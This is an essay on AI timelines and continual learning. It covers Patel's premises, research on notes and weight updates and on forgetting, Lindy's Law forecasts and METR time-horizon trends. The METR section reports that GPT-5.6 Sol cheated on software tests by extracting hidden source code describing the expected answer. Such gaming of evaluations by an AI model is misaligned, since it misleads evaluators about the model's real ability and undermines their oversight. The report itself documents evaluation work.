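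*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the same gap as a reason to put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 well below one in a thousand. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice to reach the top league of the game *StarCraft II*. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have 23 years of practice, less than 1/2,500 as much. The essay suggests that AlphaStar's win rate stopped rising partly because its human opponents learned to beat it while it stayed the same.

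The example illustrates the value of learning on the job, but it can't support such an extreme probability. The essay also argued that language models had never produced a correct and original idea in any field. Less than a year later, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, so inefficient learning had not prevented original work in that field.

### Patel's view in 2026

In December 2025 Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, which fits his earlier date of 2032. He expected companies to release partial versions first. By June 2026 he was describing how an early form might work at the end of 2027. An AI would work with someone for a week and, if that person approved of the results, update its weights with what it had learned. He presented this as a possibility and didn't say how likely it was.

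His view of notes was the same in August. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he repeated the saxophone example with an endless line of students and still concluded that none would ever play well on the first try.

Patel changed his forecast in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. Earlier in the year, he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now believes that AI will soon do AI research as well as the best people, and that this will compress years of progress into one.

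That is close to the reply Kokotajlo had given him 17 months earlier. In December 2025 Patel had called the idea "super implausible", because he couldn't see how a system without a child's ability to learn would discover the method that researchers had been seeking for decades. AI's success in mathematics later persuaded him that it could make important discoveries without that ability.

The argument's best-known advocate has largely abandoned its fourth premise but still accepts the first three. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize Problem but "can't be my video editor", and that missing learning abilities still make models less productive.

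### What Sutton, Sutskever and Karpathy think is missing

Three well-known researchers have made arguments that people often group with Patel's. Each has a different gap in mind.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks AI relies too heavily on human data. He and David Silver argue in *The Era of Experience* (2025, quoted at length by Mowshowitz) that future agents should learn from a continuous stream of their own experience. The agents' rewards should come from what happens in the world, such as a change in a measurement, rather than from a person's opinion of an action before anyone knows its result. A model that remembered every session but still learned mainly by imitating people wouldn't meet this standard.

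Sutton's argument doesn't imply a long delay, because he and Silver believe that present technology, with the right algorithms, is a good enough foundation. Mowshowitz finds it hard to see what they want that companies aren't already doing. Sutton and Silver's main example, AlphaProof, learned through ordinary reinforcement learning, with a computer checking its mathematical proofs. Patel thinks imitation can be a useful stage on the way to learning from experience. AlphaGo started from human games of Go and became superhuman, although AlphaZero, which started without them, was better.

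Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, emphasises generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* also reports his view that reinforcement learning teaches a model relatively little for the computing power it uses. He agrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a serious problem, but he wouldn't consider better memory alone enough. For example, an accountant who learns that one client wants its figures in euros may guess that its sister company does too, while a model could remember that client's preference without making the connection.

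Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He named continual learning as one of several weaknesses in current AI systems, alongside poor computer use and limited ability with images and other media, and called the problems tractable but difficult. His estimate is based on how long he thinks it will take to solve all of them, so a breakthrough in continual learning would remove only part of his reason for expecting a delay.

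If Sutskever is right, notes and long sessions are even poorer substitutes for continual learning than Patel thinks, because a model would learn too little from them. If Karpathy is right, another problem may take longer to solve than continual learning, so a delay in continual learning might not postpone AGI at all.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

The argument depends mostly on its third and fourth premises. Fixed weights delay AGI only if none of the workarounds (notes, long sessions or advance training) is good enough. In that case AGI has to wait for a fix, and the length of the wait depends on the fourth premise. The second premise is true of the weights of ordinary released models today, and the first could be much weaker without changing the conclusion about AGI.

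| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Workers are valuable mainly because they improve on the job | In many office jobs, a model with no record of earlier sessions does as well as people with years of experience in the post |
| Models do not improve on the job | A released model does better after six months in a job than on its first day, including on unfamiliar cases |
| Substitutes cannot make up for this | Employers replace experienced staff with fixed-weight models that rely on notes, long sessions or advance training, and the quality of the work holds up |
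| No fix is likely within a few years | By about 2028, a company releases a model that learns ordinary office jobs roughly as quickly as people do |

Patel's video editor would make a good test. Suppose he gave an AI editor and a capable human the same job for six months, and let the AI take notes freely. If the AI were as good on its first day as the human was after six months, it wouldn't have needed to learn the job. If it started out worse and caught up by using its notes, the third premise would be false for video editing, and so would the second if we judge learning by results. If it were still making its first-week mistakes in the sixth month, Patel would be right about that job, but we still wouldn't know how many other jobs are like it.

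## How close research is to continual learning

In 2026 researchers ran much smaller versions of the video editor test. They gave a model a series of tasks, let it change its notes or weights after each one, and measured whether it improved. Their results are the most direct evidence about Patel's fourth premise, that nobody is likely to fix the problem within a few years.

### Measuring improvement over a series of tasks

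Ordinary benchmarks measure what a model can do when it is tested. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complained in a conference talk that people in AI constantly discuss how smart agents are but hardly ever how much they learn. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that research on continual learning concentrated on the wrong problems. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines continual learning as growing competence while the world changes, and objects to treating it mainly as the avoidance of forgetting.

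That study compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The model went through several stages of training, and after each one the researchers tested it on every stage, including those still to come. If R(i, j) is the model's accuracy on task j after it has trained on the first i tasks, and K is the number of tasks, two averages summarise the results:

Backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k), for k from 1 to K − 1

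Forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k), for k from 2 to K

Suppose a model trains on invoices and then on payroll. Its invoice score falls from 80% after the invoice training to 60% after the payroll training, so it has forgotten some of what it learned, and its backward transfer is −20 points. If the invoice training also raised its payroll score from 40% to 45% before it saw any payroll examples, its forward transfer is +5 points. An employer should care most about forward transfer, because it measures whether experience with old clients helps with new ones.

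### Better notes with fixed weights

The simplest route leaves the weights alone and improves what the model reads. One such method, ACE, keeps a playbook of advice:

1. The model attempts some tasks with the playbook in its context window.
2. It reviews how the attempts went.
3. It adds, keeps or deletes individual pieces of advice.
4. It reads the revised playbook before the next tasks.

A related method, GEPA, rewrites the model's standing instructions, tries out several versions on a small set of examples and keeps the best.

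The test most like a job used a copy of Gmail. An agent had to carry out a chain of steps, each depending on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a particular email. With a playbook built from earlier attempts, a 32-billion-weight model completed 46.5% of three-step chains, compared with 32.4% without one. The playbook helped at every length, but with or without it, the success rate was close to zero by ten steps. So the agent learned from experience without any change to its weights, but not enough to do even a few minutes of office work reliably.

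Notes can also cause forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* trained Qwen3-8B on 500 examples from each of three unrelated subjects in turn: software tool use, financial question answering and biology. GEPA improved the financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared once GEPA began rewriting the instructions for biology. ACE was slightly more stable but showed the same pattern.

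This loss is less serious than a loss from the weights, because a company could save the financial instructions and reload them for financial questions. The experiment carried a single prompt from stage to stage. Separate files would have prevented the overwriting, but picking the right file is harder when they cover forty clients of the same accountancy firm than when they cover finance and biology.

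Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the notes a model writes for itself can achieve less than their supporters believe. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* and the discussion below it, he imagines a language model trained only on text from before the invention of linear algebra. Someone puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asks it a hard question that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however many notes it wrote.

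His reason is that a model produces each fragment of text by passing information through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have worked out. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. A student learns these ideas over weeks, as her brain changes. The model's weights don't change as it reads, so for every fragment it writes, it has to work out the whole subject again from the page within the same limited number of steps.

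Another researcher in the discussion replied that a model can take many more steps by writing down what it has worked out and reading it back, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations suited to itself. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more pages of the textbook. He acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment, which would require training a large model from scratch on filtered text.

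Even if Byrnes is right, his argument applies to new fields of knowledge more than to most office work. A client's preference for month-end exchange rates involves no concept that a language model lacks. Byrnes says that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do eight-hour programming tasks in an unfamiliar program just by recombining what they already knew. If that is also true of accountancy, notes might be enough for the accountant's job but not for a scientist who has to develop a new theory.

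### Updating the weights after release

The second route is to train the model on its own experience. A company collects records of the model's work along with some sign of how well it went, turns them into training examples, updates the weights, and checks that the model has kept its earlier abilities. *CLaaS* (2026) follows this plan, gathering feedback on the model's actions in deployment and rehearsing past experiences during training. In SEAL, a 2025 system by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, the model writes its own training data and then trains on it.

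The training method makes a large difference. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) uses a version of the model as its own teacher. In its original form, the teacher sees a worked demonstration in its context window, and the student learns to give the teacher's answers without seeing the demonstration. This moves what the model has learned in a session into its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* adapted the method by using the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher, which discourages large changes. On the three unrelated subjects, SDFT was the only method that left every score at or above its starting level.

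Staying close to the old model helps because a model forgets more the further an update moves it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites this as an established result from Shenfeld and colleagues (2025). The study taught Qwen3 models twenty facts in sequence, far fewer than an accountant learns in her first month. Models handled unfamiliar questions better after seeing varied examples of a fact than after strict repetition. After later lessons, a model sometimes stopped using an earlier fact, although the probabilities it gave to possible answers still showed traces of it. Some of the forgetting therefore looks more like trouble retrieving a fact than loss of it, much as French found with older networks that relearned quickly.

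#### A cause of forgetting in the output layer

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to one part of the network. A language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities. A company might train the model on Korean text in which some English token never appears.

1. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score is p − 1 when the token is the right answer and p when it isn't.
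2. The English token is never the right answer, so its gradient is always p. This is tiny but always positive, so training always pushes the score down.
3. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, divides the recent average gradient by the square root of the recent average squared gradient. If the gradient is 0.00001 every time, both numbers are 0.00001, and their ratio is 1.
4. Adam therefore takes a full-sized step, as if the gradient had been large. A common token whose gradient alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 has an average near zero and hardly moves.

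So the model steadily unlearns words just because the new text doesn't use them. Changing one line of the training algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, on models of up to 12 billion weights. The models did no worse on the new material. Combining the change with replay of old examples removed about 80% of the forgetting in one test with Korean. The change has to be applied during training, because repairing the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5%.

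This is encouraging, because such a simple fix suggests that at least part of the forgetting problem, first demonstrated in 1989, was never fundamental. But much of the forgetting remained, and a model that forgets less hasn't necessarily learned anything useful for its job.

#### Models that edit weights directly

On 2 November 2026, researchers at MIT described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights, without any training. Astra was repairing a known fault in the small model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, so the result doesn't show that Astra could teach new skills to a model without such a fault. The models it edited were also thousands of times smaller than Astra itself. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved in the work, thinks Astra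 could probably do this only because its training data described people doing the same.

Two weeks later, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model received its weights and graded answers to practice problems, and it could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight reported sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that damaged them.

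Continual learning requires gains to accumulate across sessions, but these gains didn't carry over because every session started from the original weights. The Rio Times found no independent replication of even the single-session result.

### Networks with fast and slow parts

The third route builds the division between fast and slow memory into the network. Transformer describes two such designs from Google. Titans, published in December 2024, adds a small memory module to a larger core. When an input differs from what the module predicted, the module updates its own weights to predict similar inputs better, while the core stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, updates different parts of a network at different rates, an idea borrowed from the brain's rhythms. Many researchers welcomed both as steps towards continual learning, but Transformer notes that experimental systems in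 this field are still far smaller than commercial ones.

Several methods add a similar division to an existing model:

- Sparse memory fine-tuning gives the model a large set of memory slots, of which each input uses only a few, and confines training to those slots.
- Cartridges freezes the main network and trains a small add-on to hold the content of a long text.
- In-place test-time training adjusts some weights while the model reads an input and resets them before the next one.
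- Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, trains a second network to turn a document into a small set of extra weights almost instantly, without the usual fine-tuning.

Test-time training with a reset doesn't count as continual learning, because the reset erases what the model learned. Byrnes doesn't think Doc-to-LoRA counts either, since by "real" continual learning he means acquiring new ways of thinking that keep building on one another, as a person does over a 20-year career. Doc-to-LoRA could still meet the three conditions that improvement comes from use, lasts, and doesn't erase earlier abilities, if the documents recorded the model's own work.

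In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Cartridges and in-place test-time training forgot little but also learned little. Their scores on the three subjects mostly stayed flat or fell. These results are weak evidence about Titans and Nested Learning. The study didn't test them, and they might do better because a developer can train the whole network to use its memory from the start.

### Different kinds of change need different methods

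The same study included two further tests. In one, Qwen3-8B had to learn facts that changed on Wikipedia from month to month between November 2025 and February 2026, and keep the facts that didn't. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how closely its answers match the right ones. In the other, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the following 30 days. Guessing would be right about half the time.

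| Method | What it changes | Facts that changed | Facts that stayed the same | Share prices in later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Instructions | Best score of all, about 24 | Fell from 32 to 26 | Got worse |
| SDFT | All weights | Little success | Fell from 30 to 15 | Rose to about 62% correct |
| GRPO | All weights | Up 1.6 points on average | Held up | Got worse |
| Cartridges | Small add-on | Down 0.8 points on average | Held up | About 55–58% correct |

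GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at each question and training favours those that beat the group's average. It updated facts fairly well because the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. Whether a share price rose is a much noisier signal, and from it the model learned the wrong lessons. SDFT did well on share prices, where the useful patterns are weak and build up slowly, but badly on Wikipedia, where the model had to replace outdated facts. SDFT protects against forgetting by keeping the model close to its earlier version, which made outdated facts harder to replace. It also corrupted facts that hadn't changed.

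An accountant has to replace an old tax rate the day it changes, and she has to learn gradually, from years of weak hints, which clients pay late. She also has to recognize which kind of learning new information calls for. None of the eight methods did well on every test, and the best score for changed facts was only about 24 out of 100.

The study tested only one small model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off, and the researchers warn that larger models may behave differently. By late 2026 the leading models were far more capable, and companies don't publish comparable tests of them. The results are more useful for identifying which problems are separate than for estimating how far away a solution is.

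### What companies sell, and what they predicted

Companies have widely adopted the first route, through web search and saved chats. Weight updates are available in a more limited form. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. An adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, so a company can store one for each customer. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are useful for adjusting recipes but no use for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

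The closest thing to learning on the job comes from smaller companies. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, connects an open model to a customer's software, collects feedback on the model's work and automatically retrains it. According to Inc. Russia, investors have valued Trajectory at $300 million, and its customers include the chipmaker Nvidia and Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. This shows demand for the service, but Inc. Russia reports no measurements of how much the models improve, so it is unclear whether a model retrained this way gets better at unfamiliar cases or loses earlier skills.

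Big developers also have reasons to hold back from continual learning that have little to do with whether the methods work. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of certification, not the computing time. Safety reviews, benchmark results and customers' own tests apply to one exact set of weights, so an update makes them out of date. *In-Cell Learning* proposes updates that leave the released file unchanged, but that may not reassure a cautious customer, because test results describe how a model behaves, and a useful update changes that behaviour even if the file stays the same.

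Another drawback, according to a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, is that each customer would need its own version of the model and would lose what that version had learned when switching to a newer release. With a better model coming out every few months, many customers might prefer the upgrade. Notes are easier to carry over to a new model. The lack of a mass-market product is therefore weaker evidence of technical difficulty than it seems.

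In August 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that the company had "some evidence" that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas went further and predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Douglas's prediction has almost certainly failed. With less than four weeks of the year left, no leading developer appears to have released a model that gets better at a customer's job over months and keeps its other abilities. In November Patel still couldn't use GPT-6 as his video editor. Douglas didn't say what would count as satisfying, so he could point to better notes and longer sessions. He could also be right about something that Anthropic uses only internally. Neither would have helped a business that planned on having such a model by now.

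Amodei's remark is harder to judge because he gave no date or test for it. The work on forgetting supports him to some extent, since a one-line change made such a difference. But if the whole problem were easy, one of the eight methods should have done better on changed facts. It's also unclear which problem he meant. By 2026 he was suggesting that longer context windows might be enough, which would avoid weight updates.

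### Whether a new idea would take long

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI is not necessarily far away even if none of these methods is good enough and AI needs a new idea. He asks how large the missing idea is and how long ago researchers last had one that big. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Modern deep learning, the broader approach of training networks with many layers, dates from about 2010.

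Alexander then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, if s years have passed since the last big advance, the chance that the next one takes more than another t years is s / (s + t). The median wait is therefore s years, and there is a 25% chance that the advance comes within s / 3 years. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine.

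Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures for the transformer and deep learning. The same formula gives the other figures in this table.

| Starting point | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
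| First demonstration of catastrophic forgetting, 1989 | 37 | 12 years | 37 years | 111 years |

The rule supports Alexander's main point. Someone who thinks AGI needs an idea as important as the transformer should still give that idea about a 31% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. But the estimate depends heavily on the starting point. Continual learning may be here by 2028 if it is a step the size of reasoning models, while the rule suggests a wait of decades if we count from when researchers first demonstrated the problem.

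That last row is probably too pessimistic, because few people worked on the problem in the 1990s and none of them had today's computers. Alexander argues that the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly that the rule gives an upper bound on the wait. His version has a different weakness, because it predicts some advance as large as the transformer, which may not be the one AGI needs. The next big idea might make models much cheaper to run without helping them retain what they learn.

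He also thinks a new idea would spread faster than the last one did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building larger models. A company that found a better design in 2030 would already have enough chips to train it at full size. This is plausible for a design that learns from text, but a model that learns on the job also needs months of feedback from real jobs, which extra chips won't speed up.

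Alexander expects companies to keep extending language models while that still works and to search seriously for alternatives only when it stops. He thinks a few months of confusion would follow while they tried the proposals they already had. Google's Titans and Nested Learning are two such proposals. The published results don't show that any of them would work at full size, so "a few months" seems optimistic.

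#### The argument from imitation

One reader of Alexander's essay had believed AGI was far off because they thought Byrnes had shown that nobody can turn an imitation learner into a continual learner. The reader later said, more strongly, that reinforcement learning can't do this and that the system "needs to be trained that way from the start". If so, today's language models can't be made into continual learners, because they begin as imitators of human text.

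Byrnes's essay makes the narrower claim that a model with fixed weights cannot, in practice, imitate another network's long-term learning. He describes a game-playing system that starts with random weights and improves at the Atari game *Breakout* over a million rounds of practice. A transformer is trained on the whole process to predict each move, and then its developer freezes its weights and has it continue in the same way. It can imitate a beginner or an expert, but to imitate the improvement it would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, the effect of a million changes to another network's weights. In his view, the only way to find out where a million rounds of learning lead is to run the learning algorithm itself, which is no longer imitation.

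The same limit would apply to a model imitating people. A language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, because it has read text by people at both stages, but it can't do the month of learning itself. This is a good reason to doubt that models will pick up continual learning just by reading more about people who learn. Byrnes does accept that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of learning within a session.

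The argument about imitation doesn't rule out updating the weights after release. If a company runs a training algorithm on its model's experience every night, the learning comes from that algorithm, even if the model began by imitating text. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten corrected the stronger version of the argument this way, saying that a system designed to keep learning is what's missing. The commenter also quoted Byrnes as saying he doesn't believe the later training of language models can be turned into real continual learning. That belief would matter a great deal if it were right, but the essay sets the question aside, and the argument about imitation doesn't support it. SDFT's success on three subjects in a row is a small piece of evidence against it.

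Byrnes expects somebody to invent real continual learning "sooner or later", and he expects it to be an ordinary learning algorithm that changes weights. He gives no date. If he is right that language models can't be converted, a developer would have to train a new kind of model from scratch. Companies regularly do that with their current designs, so starting again might delay them by a year or so. Finding an algorithm that works could take much longer, and we can't estimate how long from the argument from imitation.

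## Whether capability trends extend to whole jobs

The strongest evidence for early dates comes from models with fixed weights, which don't learn on the job. These models have been completing longer and longer tasks for years, and if the trend continues, they will soon finish work that takes a person a month. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 can argue that such a system would have little need for continual learning. The argument depends on how closely the tasks used to measure the trend resemble a job.

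### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon expresses an AI's success on a set of tasks as an amount of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks METR uses an expert's estimate instead.
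2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the task's length for a person, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. For example, an agent with a four-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would complete 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks.

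The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the best models had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

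METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January and recalculated the doubling times.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress since 2023 looks about a fifth faster with the new tasks, mainly because they lowered the estimate of GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The choice of tasks therefore affects the trend as well as each model's horizon.

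### Where the trend leads

Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in METR's tracker in May 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that the best models fail. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and had estimated the times for the rest.

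A different problem arose in June, when METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating attempts, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

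On 20 November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are also estimates.

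A working month is about 167 hours for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. To reach that from 16 hours, the horizon would have to double about 3.4 times (log₂(167/16)). The table also gives the result for a 40-hour week and for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, which was about 3.1 hours.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, May 2026 | 3.4 | 13.5 months | 24 months |
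| 40 hours at 50% success, September 2026 | 2.1 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 5.8 | 23 months | 40 months |

At 50% success, the horizon would reach a month between spring 2027 and spring 2028. At 80%, it would do so between spring 2028 and autumn 2029. These dates assume that the trend continues unchanged and doesn't depend on which tasks METR chose.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure that combines about 40 benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin reports that the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024 and two to three times faster after reasoning models arrived, though other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration. Naam's rule of thumb is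 that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

METR's November report on Anthropic relied partly on the company's own version of the index. Scores for Anthropic's models on that version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if the data includes models Anthropic hasn't released. The index and the time horizon agree well, but they aren't independent evidence about jobs, because both are based mostly on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

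### The case that agents can do without continual learning

Wiblin argues against Patel by pointing to the events of late 2025. In October, many people in the industry thought AI couldn't do substantial work until it became far more reliable or acquired continual learning. Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.5, and by December tens of thousands of programmers were reporting that they could leave it alone with large projects, and Karpathy was comparing the new agents to a "powerful alien tool". Wiblin could find no progress on continual learning in those months. Since agents had become much more useful without it, perhaps they can eventually do whole jobs without it too.

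He attributes this to larger training runs, which made models less likely to go wrong at each step. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of ruining its work at every step. It will complete 69 steps about half the time, since 0.99^69 is about 0.5. If the chance of error falls to 0.1%, it will complete 693 steps about half the time, so it can do tasks ten times as long without having learned anything from its earlier work.

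Long tasks also require some learning while the agent works. METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous repairs. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. An agent that could debug such a system for a month would have to keep what it learned in its context window or notes. Its success would be good evidence against Patel's premise that these substitutes for continual learning aren't enough.

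But few jobs consist of one long task. Over a year, an accountant mostly does short tasks that depend on what she learned from earlier ones. An agent could reconstruct one company's accounts in a month-long session and still remember nothing about any client the next morning. The improvement since late 2025 is therefore weaker evidence about work like an accountant's than about long software projects.

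### What METR's comparison leaves out

METR's human testers have never seen the code before and work from the same instructions as the AI, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Wiblin thinks an employee who knew the code might need far less time, possibly a tenth as much in some cases.

The test removes the advantage that Patel says makes workers valuable, because the person and the AI are both new to the work. If familiarity makes people ten times faster, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours takes an experienced employee about an hour and a half. The trend would need 3.3 more doublings to make up the difference, or a little over a year at four months each.

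A constant factor of ten would therefore only delay the result. The delay would be longer if the advantage grew with experience, or if some tasks needed knowledge that nobody had written down, because a newcomer couldn't do those tasks in any amount of time. Neither possibility would show up in METR's data, since METR chooses tasks that a newcomer can finish.

The tasks are also unusually tidy. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences from real work, which includes automatic scoring, no other agents to deal with, few limits on resources and little punishment for mistakes. Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI could replace office workers, because an agent that can't write a working program certainly can't do a programmer's job. But METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when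 people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at areas outside software, such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every four months, an area with a horizon a hundredth as long as software's would be more than two years behind.

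#### Half right is not reliable

An agent also fails often on tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could let the agent retry the mixed third, if someone could tell which attempt had worked, but retries wouldn't help with the third it always failed.

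Mythos Preview's horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80% imply a β of about 0.59. With that β, it would reach 99% success only on tasks of about four minutes. The true figure could be quite different. METR would need many more short tasks to measure it, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others. If it does, reaching eight hours at 99% would take almost seven doublings, or more than two years at one every four months.

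How much this matters depends on the job. A programmer can run tests and discard a bad attempt, while an accountant usually gets one attempt at filing a client's tax return.

### Whether companies are buying the improvement

Toby Ord argued in 2025 that longer horizons came mostly from spending more on each task, which would make them less useful. Summarising the evidence in January 2026, Wiblin said that costs had risen exponentially along with the horizons, and that an hour of an agent's work sometimes cost hundreds of dollars, about as much as an hour of a software engineer's. At that price, another tenfold increase in thinking time would have made agents much more expensive than people.

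Wiblin largely withdrew this conclusion in July. Redwood Research had analysed METR's results and found that when agents succeeded, their work cost about 3% of what a person's would have, and that this proportion stayed about the same as tasks got longer. Agents were writing hundreds or thousands of times more reasoning than a few years earlier, but mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks, which would have taken a person longer too. The price of each token had also fallen.

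If 3% is right, companies could run a model for about 30 times longer before it cost as much as a person. That could produce a one-time improvement in performance, after which the trend would continue at its old rate. The 3% figure comes from one analysis of one benchmark and applies to tasks on which the agent succeeded.

A later METR experiment found that extra spending helped much less on harder, open-ended work. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task that volunteers had been working on for two years. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and the best two agents achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR also estimated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve equal gains. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a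 new metric*. With a budget above a model's horizon, hiring a person would produce larger gains than using the model.

So Ord's argument about the cost of use looks wrong for the tasks METR normally measures, but buying more thinking time probably won't let agents complete work that is beyond them. Redwood's analysis doesn't address his other point, that reinforcement learning uses computing power very inefficiently. Longer tasks could make this worse, because an agent that practises on a week-long task may get only one score, unless its developer can also score partial progress. But reinforcement learning has kept working so far despite the inefficiency, and Wiblin credits it with much of the improvement in late 2025.

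### Success on real work at OpenAI and Google

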